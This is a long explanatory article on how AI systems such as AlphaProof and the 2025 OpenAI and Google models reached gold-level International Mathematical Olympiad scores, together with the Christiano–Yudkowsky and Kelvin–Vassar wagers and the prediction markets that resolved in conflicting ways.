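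1. A neural network with 3 billion parameters learns from about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics. It then studies about 300,000 individual proof steps that people wrote for mathlib.
2. A version of Gemini translates about 1 million problems from prose into about 80 million Lean statements. Many translations are inaccurate, but this does little harm, because a wrong translation is still a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.
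3. For each position, the network suggests tactics and estimates how far away the end of the proof is. A search program tries the tactics in Lean and spends more time on the promising lines.
4. The network learns from the proofs and disproofs that Lean has accepted, and the improved network returns to stage 3 with more problems.

Each tactic subtracts one point from the network's reward, which trains it to find short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into separate cases, only the longest branch counts. If one case needs 3 more steps and the other 10, the value of the position is −10, not −13. The main training took about 80,000 chip-days on Google's AI chips, or 20 days on 4,000 of them.

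AlphaProof can use more computation on a hard problem in two ways. The first is to search for longer. On collections of old IMO and Putnam problems, raising the average search from 2 minutes to 12 hours of one chip's time per problem increased the share solved by over 10 percentage points. The second is to generate variations of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and repeat the training loop on those. This added another 15 percentage points but could take hundreds of chip-days per problem. The team used this second method during the 2024 IMO.

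Proofs from formal provers can look very strange. On the hardest problem at the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof worked through a long series of cases, whereas a student would normally establish general properties of the function and build on them. Epoch AI doubted that working through cases this way would help with most interesting mathematics, though Lean guaranteed that the proof was correct.

### How a language model writes a proof

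An LLM that works in prose gets the problem in the same form as students do. It writes out a long chain of reasoning, in which it can try an idea, find a mistake and start again, and then writes a solution. Reinforcement learning makes it more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to good solutions. The system may also run many chains in parallel and compare or combine the results.

The hard part is deciding which solutions are good. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes one open method. An LLM writes a solution, lists its mistakes in an error report and revises the solution to fix them, repeating this until it finds no more errors. The method relies on the model's own judgement instead of a proof checker's exact check, so it works only if the model is better at spotting mistakes than at avoiding them.

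OpenAI and Google said much less about their 2025 systems. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, quotes Google as saying that its model explored several solutions in parallel and could combine them. Google also said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning on reasoning and theorem-proving data, given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints about olympiad problems to its instructions.

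OpenAI emphasised how general its method was. In the announcement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Alexander Wei, who led the work, credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in using more computing power at test time. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that three people did the work in two months, using techniques for tasks whose results are hard to verify. The model's output also indicated that it could not solve problem 6, which suggests it had some ability to judge its own work. Jiang's *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025) includes a statement from Brown that OpenAI had collected and curated high-quality mathematical data for training.

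Neither company explained how it had scored prose proofs during training, the step van Doorn and Buzzard had thought would need Lean. They also did not say how much computing power the models used or how many attempts they made at each solution. In Asher's thread on the OpenAI result, Jiang doubted that the model was as general as it sounded. He pointed out that DeepMind had also used general techniques to train AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go.

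Lean may even have contributed to the success of Google's prose system. A user in the same thread noticed AlphaProof researchers in the acknowledgements and wondered whether Google had used Lean to train a checker for prose. Epoch AI had already thought it plausible that some of the model's training data came from AlphaProof. Google's phrase "theorem-proving data" is consistent with both ideas but confirms neither.

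### A failed prediction or a close race

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025, Google on 21 July, and Harmonic its Lean proofs on 28 July. These dates do not show which system solved the problems first, because the IMO had asked companies to delay their announcements and Harmonic waited until the agreed date. Harmonic's claim to gold is open to dispute, but the nine-day gap is almost no evidence of how formal and informal proving compare.

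The formal systems' silver in 2024 also depended on that year's gold cutoff. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four problems completely, which would have been enough for gold in three of the ten years up to 2024, according to Epoch AI. With one of those years' cutoffs, the two systems would have reached a gold-level score in 2024, a year before any prose system, though not within the students' time limit.

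AlphaProof, the favourite, did not publicly take part in 2025. In June Patrick Massot, a mathematician who works with Lean, had reported in Jiang's thread that the team was not interested, because a gold medal would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure. Massot thought this might be a bluff. After the contest Google said that it was still developing AlphaProof but did not publish a 2025 score for it, so nobody can check Epoch AI's 70% forecast. Google did not say why it had chosen prose over formal proofs. It may have decided that prose was more promising, or more useful for a general product.

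Both companies' LLMs solved problem 3, so Epoch AI's 5% forecast scores 4.3 bits of surprise. Greg Burnham, who wrote the article, said afterwards that he had not expected LLMs to improve at proofs so soon. He also noted that problem 3 was unusually easy that year, with more than 15% of contestants solving it. This makes the result less impressive, but the forecast applied to problem 3 regardless of its difficulty.

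It was reasonable to believe that a formal system would probably win gold first, and that belief was narrowly wrong. The stronger belief, that an AI could not reach this level without a proof checker, was wrong unless Lean played a hidden part in training both models. Thaman wrote that the assumption of a formal system had "turned out to be weak". Asher admitted that he and many others were wrong, and suggested that researchers training Lean provers were not getting enough out of their data.

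### Both routes in 2026

Celia and dots-note-3.0 earned their perfect scores in July 2026 by the prose route, but by then it had partly merged with the formal route. AlphaProof chose one tactic at a time with a search program built around a small network, whereas newer Lean provers such as Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2 are LLMs that write Lean code. Rute had already observed in July 2025 that general LLM methods could be applied to Lean almost directly.

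*Discover and Prove*, an open system by Liu and colleagues, starts in prose and finishes in Lean, as Magenta does. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B finds an answer in prose, using the cycle of error reports and revisions, and writes it into the Lean statement. Goedel-Prover-V2 then tries to prove the completed statement. The system proved 36 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems in Lean. Of the 340 problems that ask for an answer, it proved 19, or about 6%.

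Liu and colleagues also report that leading LLMs find the right answer to over 80% of a set of problems, while formal provers prove under 10% of them. This comparison overstates the gap, because the first figure counts correct answers and the second counts complete proofs. But it does show that an LLM can often find the answer in prose long before an open prover can verify it.

The original argument for a proof checker still applies when nobody has agreed to grade the proof. In Jiang's thread, Rute asked whether Lean users would read an AI's claimed solution to an open conjecture if it were written only in prose. One replied "No", and another, Chris Birkbeck, would give it about ten minutes.

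## Wagers between individuals on olympiad gold

Christiano's public wager was with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. They staked no money. In February 2022, after OpenAI had announced a theorem prover that could solve two IMO problems, Christiano published both numbers in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) and described how he would change his views on AI if he lost.

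### What the two disagreed about

The bet came out of a longer argument about "takeoff", the speed at which AI goes from being useful to transforming the world. In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano expected a fairly smooth takeoff, with AI speeding up the whole economy for years before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky thought a sudden jump with little economic warning, or "hard takeoff", was more likely.

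To test their views early, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for near-term events to which they would assign different probabilities. Yudkowsky named several that seemed more likely on Christiano's view, such as the world economy doubling within four years, or somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth and gave a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, but that bet could take over twenty years to settle. A bet on olympiad gold would settle within four years.

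Yudkowsky's case for gold was that existing provers seemed to lack a key idea, comparable to the mix of neural networks and search behind the Go program AlphaGo, and that somebody might find it at any time. He said in November 2021 that he would not be surprised at all by a run of shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023 and olympiad gold in 2024. He also doubted that anyone can usually rule out an advance in AI more than about two years ahead. He had once asked a group of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. Only one answered, naming a test of working out what pronouns refer to, and by Yudkowsky's account AI passed it the year after the two years ended.

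Christiano agreed that theorem proving had much room for progress, because it had attracted little investment and spending could grow many times over. But he didn't expect this to be enough for gold within four years. He had almost no trend to extrapolate, so his forecast was mostly a judgement of how hard olympiad problems are for a machine.

### How old exam papers raised Christiano's number

Christiano first put the probability of gold in 2024 at about 1%. After a little more thought, he raised it to perhaps 2%, and then gave less than 4% for gold by the end of 2025. He was relying on his memory of the olympiad, which he had attended in 2008.

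He then considered how a very impressive theorem prover would do on each olympiad paper from 2011 to 2020. Gold seemed possible in 2011 and 2015, difficult but possible in 2012, 2017, 2018 and 2019, and unlikely in the other four years. The prover's prospects were much better than he had expected.

Christiano had underestimated how often four complete solutions are enough for gold. By his count, a contestant could miss two problems and still win gold in 2011, 2012, 2015 and 2017. Some of the late problems, which students find hardest, also looked solvable by brute force. And a company that narrowly failed one year could try again the next, until it got a paper that suited its system. Christiano said he felt bad about his original 4% forecast and deserved to lose some points. He raised his forecast for gold to 8% and kept 4% for the harder feat of solving the most difficult problem on the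 paper.

Christiano made the whole revision within a week, so it did not reflect any improvement in AI. In a 2025 comment on Manifold, before that year's contest, he called his first estimates a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He also said the claim was likely to be one of his worse ones because Yudkowsky had chosen it as the one he disagreed with most. Christiano suspected that a wish to be consistent had kept his final number too low.

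Yudkowsky put less work into his forecast. Another participant had told him that Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave about an 8% chance that the IMO Grand Challenge would be met by 2025. Yudkowsky doubled that, and said he would have to look into the subject before deciding how much higher to go. Christiano invited him to raise his forecast before the bet began, so that he could earn more credit for a win. Yudkowsky apparently didn't, and after emailing him, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

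### The stake in bits

Christiano measured the stake by the difference between the two forecasters' surprise in bits:

| | Surprise if an AI won gold | Surprise if none did |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 8% | 3.64 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 2.64 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Difference | 1 bit to Yudkowsky | 0.13 bits to Christiano |

The stakes come from the two men's probabilities of a gold, 16% for Yudkowsky and 8% for Christiano. If there is a gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit. If there isn't, he loses log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits, which Christiano rounded to an eighth. The stakes are unequal because both men expected no gold, and Christiano was only slightly more confident of it. The bet is even if the true probability of gold is about 11.6%, and it favors Yudkowsky if the probability is higher.

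One bit means that someone who trusted both men equally before the gold would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after it, or two thirds against one third. If no AI had won gold, that person's trust in Christiano would have risen from 50% to only about 52%, so Yudkowsky would have to lose about eight such bets to cancel one win. If Christiano had stayed at 4%, he would have lost 2 bits.

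A commenter thought that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too strong a reaction to a forecast that neither he nor Christiano had spent much time on, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano replied that the factor of two follows if you treat the forecasters as rival experts and weight them by their record. But he agreed that it was unreasonable as advice to readers, and moved it to a footnote. The commenter was right that a few hours of thought about olympiad papers can't count for much in an argument about the future of AI. Christiano wrote that the bet mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in.

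Christiano was also uneasy about which side he was on. Another commenter guessed that most people in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, and Christiano said he would have preferred to hold the forecast closer to 50%.

### The updates Christiano promised

Christiano said a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A gold would also raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on who puts engineering effort into a problem and less on the slow growth of AI models.

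The first of these changes doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so the gold counts as 1 bit of evidence. Combined with his 8% forecast for gold, this implies that he thought gold was about 13% likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and about 6% likely if it wasn't. The change on hard takeoff is slightly larger, at 1.2 bits.

Christiano said his updates would go in the same direction but be somewhat smaller if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems. A silver or bronze would not change his views, since he already put the chance of one at about 20%. By these terms, he had no reason to update on Google DeepMind's silver-level score in 2024, but the gold in 2025 warranted the smaller update.

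It is unconfirmed whether Christiano has published new probabilities since the 2025 contest. Before the contest, he wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations. That fits his 8% forecast well, because an event with an 8% chance should need roughly that much progress. Any later change in his views would also reflect everything else that happened in AI after 2022. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted in *google and openai get 2025 imo gold* that many people's probabilities for 2040 were already far above 40%.

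### "By the end of 2025" or "built before the IMO"

Yudkowsky and Christiano had described slightly different events. Yudkowsky forecast only that "the technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025, and suggested that a test on old olympiad problems the AI had not trained on could show this. Christiano's wording required an AI built before the olympiad it attempted, under the Grand Challenge's time limits. Both men had dropped the Grand Challenge's open-source rule, which Yudkowsky had objected to and Christiano had said in November 2021 that he didn't care about.

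The end-of-2025 deadline was a bigger problem, because solutions to the olympiad appear online within about a day and an AI trained that autumn could have seen them. One trader on Manifold called the deadline "nuts" for this reason, and expected a company to claim that it had filtered the problems out of its training data. Another asked Yudkowsky how he would rule on a doubtful case. He answered that he and Christiano would probably work out how the debate had settled and write it up.

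Christiano first replied on Manifold that he would judge only on the 2025 olympiad. His longer comment then set out the terms on which he would concede:

- The AI could write its proofs in prose or in any formal language. It could generate many candidates, but it had to choose one proof per problem itself.
- Only complete solutions would count, and the system had 4.5 hours for each day's problems. If a company gave no running time for a system that seemed to need a lot of computing power, he would assume it had taken too long.
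- The company had to fix its software, its settings and its hardware before the contest. It could not run a hundred systems and report the one that won.
- He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky would accept this reading. For the looser version, in which a company could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year, he would have said 10% instead of 8%. If Yudkowsky claimed victory on that basis, Christiano wrote, they hadn't been predicting the same event. The difference between 16% and 10% would have been small, at log₂(0.16/0.10) = 0.68 bits.

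### How the bet ended

The timing of the results made most of these worries irrelevant. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced their 2025 results within a week of the first exam and said they had kept to the students' time limit. Christiano had said he would give the benefit of the doubt to an attempt made less than a week after the contest, unless there was a clear sign that the company had adjusted its system after a failure.

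Outsiders still could not check whether either result met the rule against choosing a lucky run, because neither company said how many attempts it had made. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that July that a team of students would do much better if its leader could submit only the best of six solutions to each problem, or quietly withdraw after a bad day. He declined to comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance. His objection is a good reason to be careful when comparing AI systems with students or with each other, but not a strong reason to reopen the bet, since Christiano's terms let a system choose among its own candidate proofs and IMO coordinators marked Google's solutions.

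On the day of OpenAI's announcement, commenters under Christiano's post disagreed about whether the announcement settled the bet. A commenter later reported that the linked Manifold market had resolved Yes "with Paul confirming". That market required an acknowledgement from only one of the two men, and it is unconfirmed whether Yudkowsky gave his own verdict.

Yudkowsky therefore won 1 bit. But his own forecast also implied that gold was unlikely, and the result surprised him by 2.64 bits. The win is evidence that he was less wrong than Christiano about this event, but it provides little evidence about takeoff, the subject of their original argument.

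### The "hardest problem" claim

Mowshowitz thought the result was less clear than it seemed, because Christiano had largely been doubting that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Christiano did say he was more confident about that, putting the chance of a solution at 4%, but he had also put the chance of gold at 8% and lost on that forecast. The 4% forecast has to be checked separately.

Christiano would have liked to pick the hardest problem after seeing the exam, but thought it better to commit to a rule. His rule selects problem 6 by default. It selects problem 3 if problem 6 is geometry, or if problem 3 is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra. The rule reflects his view that geometry is easier for machines and unusual combinatorics problems are harder.

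| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | Algebra | Combinatorics |
| Problem 2 | Number theory | Geometry |
| Problem 3 | Combinatorics | Number theory |
| Problem 4 | Geometry | Number theory |
| Problem 5 | Combinatorics | Algebra |
| Problem 6 | Algebra | Combinatorics |
| "Hardest" under the rule | Problem 3 | Problem 6 |
| Problems that AI solved | 1, 2, 4 and 6 | 1 to 5 |

The claim held in both years. The 2025 case is simple, since problem 6 was combinatorics and neither OpenAI's nor Google's model solved it. Sorting the other problems differently would not change the rule's choice. The models were also not close to solving problem 6. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder.

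In 2024 Christiano's claim depended on its exception for combinatorics. AlphaProof solved problem 6, the hardest on the paper for students, but his rule selected problem 3, which AlphaProof did not solve. If he had used problem 6 every year, or whichever problem students found hardest, his claim would have held only because of the time limit, since the systems took up to three days. He had written the exception in 2021 because he expected combinatorics to be the obstacle, and both problems that the 2024 systems missed were combinatorics.

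Commenters had criticized the rule from both directions in 2022. One pointed out that a machine with the right algebra command could prove problem 3 from 2005 in one line, and said he would give the "hardest problem" a higher probability than gold. Christiano partly agreed. He estimated a 2–3% chance each year that the chosen problem would be an inequality in three variables, or perhaps 10% over four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would then solve it. Those estimates imply a 5% chance from such inequalities alone, which is more than his 4% forecast, but he left the forecast unchanged.

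The other critic had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest for school students with harder problems than the IMO's. He thought gold was far more likely than a solution to the hardest problem, because a specialised system could get 14 points from geometry and then need only an easy combinatorics problem and one or two in algebra or number theory. He argued that the two probabilities could be close only if the bet was restricted to general problem-solvers. He was right about the size of the gap, but it also applied to general models, which won gold in 2025 without solving problem 6.

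Christiano had given the claim a 4% chance, so its failure carried only 0.06 bits of surprise for him. He gained nothing against Yudkowsky, who never gave a probability for it. Christiano had also proposed a side bet on whether an AI that won gold would solve all six problems. He put that at about 20% and suspected that Yudkowsky would say at least 50%, but they didn't agree on a bet. The 2025 models solved five. Celia and dots-note-3.0 achieved perfect scores in 2026, a year after the period his forecasts covered.

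### The $500 bet with Michael Vassar

In 2023, a forecaster named Kelvin bet Michael Vassar $500 at even odds that an AI would win IMO gold by 2026. Vassar is a former president of the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. They made the bet on Twitter, and Kelvin described it in the post *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. At even odds, the bet was worth taking for Kelvin only if Kelvin thought gold was more than 50% likely, and for Vassar only if he thought it was less likely than that. The conditions resembled those of a Metaculus question that counts only the most recent olympiad, except that a closed-source AI could also qualify. Mowshowitz agreed to decide the outcome if they disagreed.

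Kelvin divided reasoning into intuition, the quality of a first guess, and search, which improves on that guess through further thought. He believed language models could already learn good intuition from enough good data, but their search was poor. A typical system wrote out a whole solution, checked it, and started over if it failed, without saving partial work or trying smaller problems first. Kelvin expected large gains from fixing this, as had happened with programs that learned Go by playing against themselves.

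He also hoped the bet would make people commit to a view. He thought that once AI could beat humans at mathematics, people would no longer be better at anything fundamental, and that anyone who disagreed should say so before it happened. Vassar asked how Kelvin would react if AI didn't come close. Kelvin said he would conclude that search was much harder in mathematics than in games, and that superintelligence was further away, even if language models were replacing many jobs.

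Commenters mostly accepted that Kelvin might win but doubted that a win would mean much. One gave a 30–35% chance of gold by 2026 for an AI that had not trained on old contest problems, and thought that research mathematics needs quite different abilities. Kelvin replied that students also practise on old problems. Another commenter expected an AI that would be excellent at mathematics but incompetent at most real tasks.

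The writer of a further comment, apparently Christiano, treated gold as a much stronger signal than he had in his 2022 post. He thought the olympiad was not very far from the work of human scientists, though the hardest research problems took perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as long. If an AI had won gold in 2023, he would have expected transformative AI well before 2030. He did not say what he would conclude from a gold in 2025.

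Kelvin probably won the bet. "By 2026" could mean before the year began or by its end, but the July 2025 results met either deadline. Mowshowitz, the agreed judge, described both companies' results as gold medal performances in an article that month, so Vassar would probably have lost a dispute. Whether Vassar paid is unconfirmed.

Kelvin's reasoning is harder to judge than his forecast. After the silver-level result in 2024, he described success as a straightforward use of the self-play methods behind AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself. That was a fair description of AlphaProof, but the 2025 models worked differently, and neither company revealed enough to show whether they succeeded because of better search.

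### Other personal wagers

Mikhail Samin, quoted in Mowshowitz's article, said that in 2023 he had bet on AI winning gold by 2027, at a probability above 70%. At exactly 70%, his surprise at AI winning would be 0.51 bits. He did not name his opponent or the stake there, so the forecast is less useful as a record than Kelvin's. A commenter on Kelvin's post mentioned backing out of a similar bet, though he still expected AI to win.

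People close to the winning systems might have bet against a gold in 2025. Alexander Wei, who led the OpenAI team whose model won gold that year, told Sequoia Capital that Noam Brown had asked him during his first week at the company when a model would do so. Wei thought it was really unlikely to happen in 2025.

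## Prediction markets on olympiad gold and their disputed resolutions

About 2,900 people traded on the wager between Christiano and Yudkowsky in a Manifold market, using the site's play money, mana (Ṁ). On Polymarket, which uses real money, 929 people traded about $1 million on whether an AI would win IMO gold in 2025. The Manifold market resolved Yes after OpenAI and Google announced their results, but Yes shares on Polymarket ended up selling for a tenth of a cent.

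Similar questions on other platforms also have conflicting answers, mostly because each question had its own conditions for what counted as a gold.

### What each question required

The market on the wager would resolve Yes if either of the two men acknowledged that an AI built before the contest had reached gold.

A separate Manifold market on the 2025 contest required an AI to reach a gold-medal score on the problems, in prose or in a formal language, within the students' time limits and without using the internet or seeing the problems beforehand. The market didn't require anyone's acknowledgement, but reliable publications had to report the result within a month of the contest. The creator chose a month to leave time for marking while limiting the chance that solutions would enter a model's training data.

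Kalshi, an American real-money exchange, ran a market titled *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* on whether an AI had "won the gold medal". Only students receive IMO medals, though an AI can reach a gold-medal score. Kalshi named the IMO Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, which funds the AIMO Prize, to verify the outcome.

Polymarket chose nearly the same authorities. According to Struct, a site that lists Polymarket trades, the 2025 market would resolve Yes if any AI "gets a gold medal" by the end of the year. Its resolution sources were the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, and the rules added that it would resolve Yes if either source showed that an AI had won the challenge or the prize. Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* has the same wording with later dates.

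Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) asks for a date and excludes closed systems such as OpenAI's and Google's. Two small Manifold markets covered only models that outsiders knew about before the 2025 IMO. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required a model that at least some people outside the company could use. *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* also accepted a model that a public paper had described in detail.

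In the table, "by" gives the latest possible date for a price.

| Question | Size | Price of Yes, or median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, the wager | 2,900 traders, Ṁ5 million | 81–85% in early 2025, 45% by 12 July 2025 | Yes |
| Manifold, IMO 2025 | 294 traders, Ṁ250,000 | 69%, later 52%, then 44% by 1 July 2025 | Unconfirmed, but the results fit the rules for Yes |
| Manifold, publicly accessible model | 35 traders, Ṁ10,000 | Unconfirmed | No, 29 July 2025 |
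| Manifold, published model | 19 traders, Ṁ1,933 | 12% by 4 July 2025, 5% after the contest | Unconfirmed |
| Kalshi, 2025 | $88,019 | 30¢, probably in spring 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Polymarket 2025, listed by Struct | 929 traders, about $1 million | 0.1¢ in the last trades | No, judging by the last trades |
| Polymarket, 2026 | $10,014 | 60–72¢ in May, 82¢ in June, 15–22% by 23 August 2026 | Open in August 2026 |
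| Metaculus, open-source AI | 296 forecasters | 15 August 2026, as of October 2025 | Open in October 2025 |

Readers may find a version of the market on the wager labelled "N/A", with a resolution date of 9 December and no trading volume. Manifold already showed that label in April 2025, so it can't refer to the outcome of the July contest.

### How one result gave opposite answers

Suppose a trader in spring 2025 felt sure that an AI would reach a gold-level score that July. Yes shares traded at about 70% on Manifold and, according to a commenter there, about 30% on the real-money markets. The lower price looks like a bargain, so she buys 1,000 Yes shares on Polymarket for $300, expecting them to pay $1,000. In July two companies announce gold-level scores, but by the end of the year her 1,000 shares are worth about $1 in total.

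Another commenter had already suggested that the gap arose because the cheaper markets were probably about an open-source AI. The Grand Challenge did require one, and the AIMO Prize required an approved competition. Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi therefore had to forecast both whether an AI would reach gold and whether one of the named bodies would recognise it.

If the two prices were right, a gold-level score had a 70% chance and a recognised one 30%, so the chance of recognition after a gold-level score was 30/70, or about 43%. That was far too high, because the Grand Challenge committee had been inactive for years and AlphaProof, the favourite, was a closed system that Google had shown no sign of releasing before the contest. The real-money price was therefore too high for the event that the rules described, even though it seemed to reflect low expectations of AI.

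Holders of Yes shares on Polymarket still had an argument. The first sentence of the rules was about an AI getting a gold medal, which is how most news reports described the July results. The rules also made winning the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize enough for Yes, without ruling out other ways to qualify. But those two competitions were the resolution sources, and neither is known to have declared a winner in 2025. Buzzard had also defended the Grand Challenge's strict rules that July. No is the better reading of the rules, although a casual buyer would be unlikely to guess that from the question's title.

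A small Manifold market supports the view that the named authorities were the deciding factor in how such markets resolved. *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* listed several school olympiads as options, each requiring an AI to "win Gold" before the end of 2025. That wording is about as literal as Polymarket's, but the market didn't depend on an outside body, and its creator resolved the mathematics option Yes.

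In Struct's list of the last Polymarket trades for 2025, one person bought 300 No shares at 99.9 cents each, for a possible profit of 30 cents. Another sold 264 Yes shares for 26 cents in total. At these prices, traders almost certainly expected No. The official result is unconfirmed, as is whether anyone formally challenged it.

How Kalshi settled its question is also unconfirmed. Its rules pointed to No unless one of the two named verifiers recognised a gold, but an exchange can interpret its own rules, so Polymarket's outcome does not prove what Kalshi's was.

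### What the official results could confirm

For two days OpenAI had the only claim to gold, based on marking by former medallists. On 20 July Thang Luong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that nobody could claim a medal without the IMO's marking guideline, which the organisers had not made public. Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* (2025) quotes his warning that losing one point would turn the gold into a silver. His arithmetic was right, since OpenAI's claimed score was exactly the gold cutoff.

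The objection mattered less for the market on the wager, since Christiano's terms allowed a company to grade its own results. It mattered even less after 21 July, when Google announced a score that IMO coordinators had certified, because either result was enough to resolve the market Yes.

The IMO certified Google's proofs but not how Google had produced them. Its president, Gregor Dolinar, said it could not validate the methods, including how much computing power was used, whether humans were involved or whether the results could be reproduced, Scientific American reported. Manifold's market on the 2025 contest had rules about time limits, internet access and seeing the problems early, but traders had to rely on the companies' own statements about whether they had followed them.

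### Prices from 2022 to June 2025

From the start, Manifold traders considered an AI gold more likely than either party to the wager did. In a comment under Christiano's 2022 post, one trader reported pushing the new market down from 58% to 40%. At 40%, the eventual gold was a surprise of 1.3 bits, compared with 3.6 bits under Christiano's forecast and 2.6 under Yudkowsky's. This is only weak evidence that the traders understood the problem better, because one person could move the price by 18 points, and the price in a new play-money market may reflect only its first few traders.

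News of Google's work moved the price most. Notes on Manifold's price chart link a rise of 20 percentage points to an article, later retracted, that reported a silver-level result by DeepMind, and a further rise of 30 points to DeepMind's own announcement in July 2024. By early 2025, when traders were discussing OpenAI's new reasoning models, the price had reached 81–85%, which one trader called "a pretty crazy vibeshift" from the year before.

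The price then fell. The separate market on the 2025 contest went from 69% with 142 traders to 52% with 216, and then to 44% with 294 no later than 1 July. The market on the wager was at 45% by 12 July. The two prices should be close, because after 2024 only the 2025 contest could settle either question.

The decline probably began in the spring, after public language models did badly on the USAMO. Traders knew about Gemini 2.5 Pro's better score soon afterwards, but they disagreed about what it meant. One commenter on Manifold pointed out that the exam took place on 19 and 20 March and the much better score came from a model tested on 2 April. He seemed to suspect that the new model had seen the solutions. If so, he wrongly dismissed a real improvement because he couldn't distinguish it from a leak.

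### The week of the contest

Students sat the 2025 papers on 15 and 16 July. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests language models on new competitions before the problems can enter their training data, then gave the papers to public models. None scored 40%, including GPT-5, which came out after the contest and was added later. The July scores were lower, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 31% (13 of 42 points). *google and openai get 2025 imo gold* gives 11.9% (5 points) for xAI's Grok 4.

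These scores appeared about a day before OpenAI's announcement. A commenter in a later forum discussion said the odds of gold had still been about 50% a week earlier, but fell to about 26% as no company reported an attempt. The commenter did not name the market, though 50% is close to the 45% that Manifold showed by 12 July.

A week without news of an AI gold should hardly have moved the price if companies had agreed to hold back their results. According to Mikhail Samin, whom *google and openai get 2025 imo gold* quotes, companies working with the IMO met its representatives on 16 July and agreed to wait until at least 28 July to announce. (The IMO later let Google announce earlier.) Under that agreement, a company with a gold would be as quiet as one without. A fall from 50% to 26% would be reasonable if a week without news were about 2.8 times as likely when no AI had won gold as when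 one had. That would be a fair estimate if companies usually announced a gold within days.

Traders could not easily have known about the agreement. Some may also have worried that no company would attempt the contest, or that one would attempt it and publish nothing. That concern was sensible by 18 July, but the earlier price of 50% already reflected some of it.

OpenAI announced its result early on Saturday 19 July, and the market later resolved Yes. The size of the price jump in the first hours is unconfirmed. Someone who bought at 26% and held until the market resolved would have received almost four times their stake.

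The forecasts got worse as the contest approached. The surprise at the outcome would have been 0.23 bits at a price of 85%, 1.15 bits at 45% and 1.94 bits at 26%. Samin, who had bet on AI winning, wrote afterwards that the olympiad markets had been "incredibly underpriced, especially for the past year". The outcome is consistent with his view, but also with the prices having been reasonable and the result a surprise.

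### What traders could have known

Nobody outside OpenAI could have priced in its model. Noam Brown, who worked on it, said the result was brand new and surprised even many researchers at the company. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI decided to test the model on the olympiad after seeing how it did on related tasks. The company had not entered the contest, so traders could not have found it on a list of entrants.

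Traders had more clues about Google. AlphaProof's silver-level result was a year old, and Epoch AI had pointed out before the contest that the best general language models could by then solve two of the six problems on the 2025 USAMO. Google had also claimed a USAMO score of 49% for Deep Think, a then-unreleased version of Gemini. A trader could guess from this that public models were some months behind the best private ones.

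In a public discussion on 28 June, Joseph Myers said that AI developers who wanted independent marking should have approached the IMO some time earlier, so that coordinators could mark their scripts after the students'. Buzzard replied that he had emailed the organisers. Myers and Buzzard (2025) did not say who had signed up, but their exchange showed that official marking for AI was feasible.

None of this clearly suggested a gold medal. A score of 49% would be about 21 olympiad points, 14 short of the 2025 cutoff. One commenter later estimated that Deep Think combined with AlphaGeometry would have reached 58%, close to silver, and thought it was reasonable to expect silver after a few more months of progress. He still considered the actual score a huge jump.

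Another commenter argued that traders make a general mistake about tests of AI. Once a model earns 5 out of 7 on one olympiad problem, he wrote, people should expect about 30 points on the whole paper soon, because developers will keep doing what already works. His argument explains why scores can rise faster than people expect, but it's less useful for pricing a bet on one contest with a fixed date. In 2025, 30 points would have won silver.

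The exam itself was better evidence, if Epoch AI was right that five of the problems were within AI's known abilities. A skilled trader could have read the problems on 16 July, reached the same view and bought Yes. She would still have needed to believe that some company had a model able to write five complete proofs in one sitting, with no points to spare. A price near 50% was defensible on the public evidence. The later drop to 26% is harder to defend if it was due to silence and the scores of public models, because those models were never the likely winners.

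### The market on public models and the Huang–Yang pipeline

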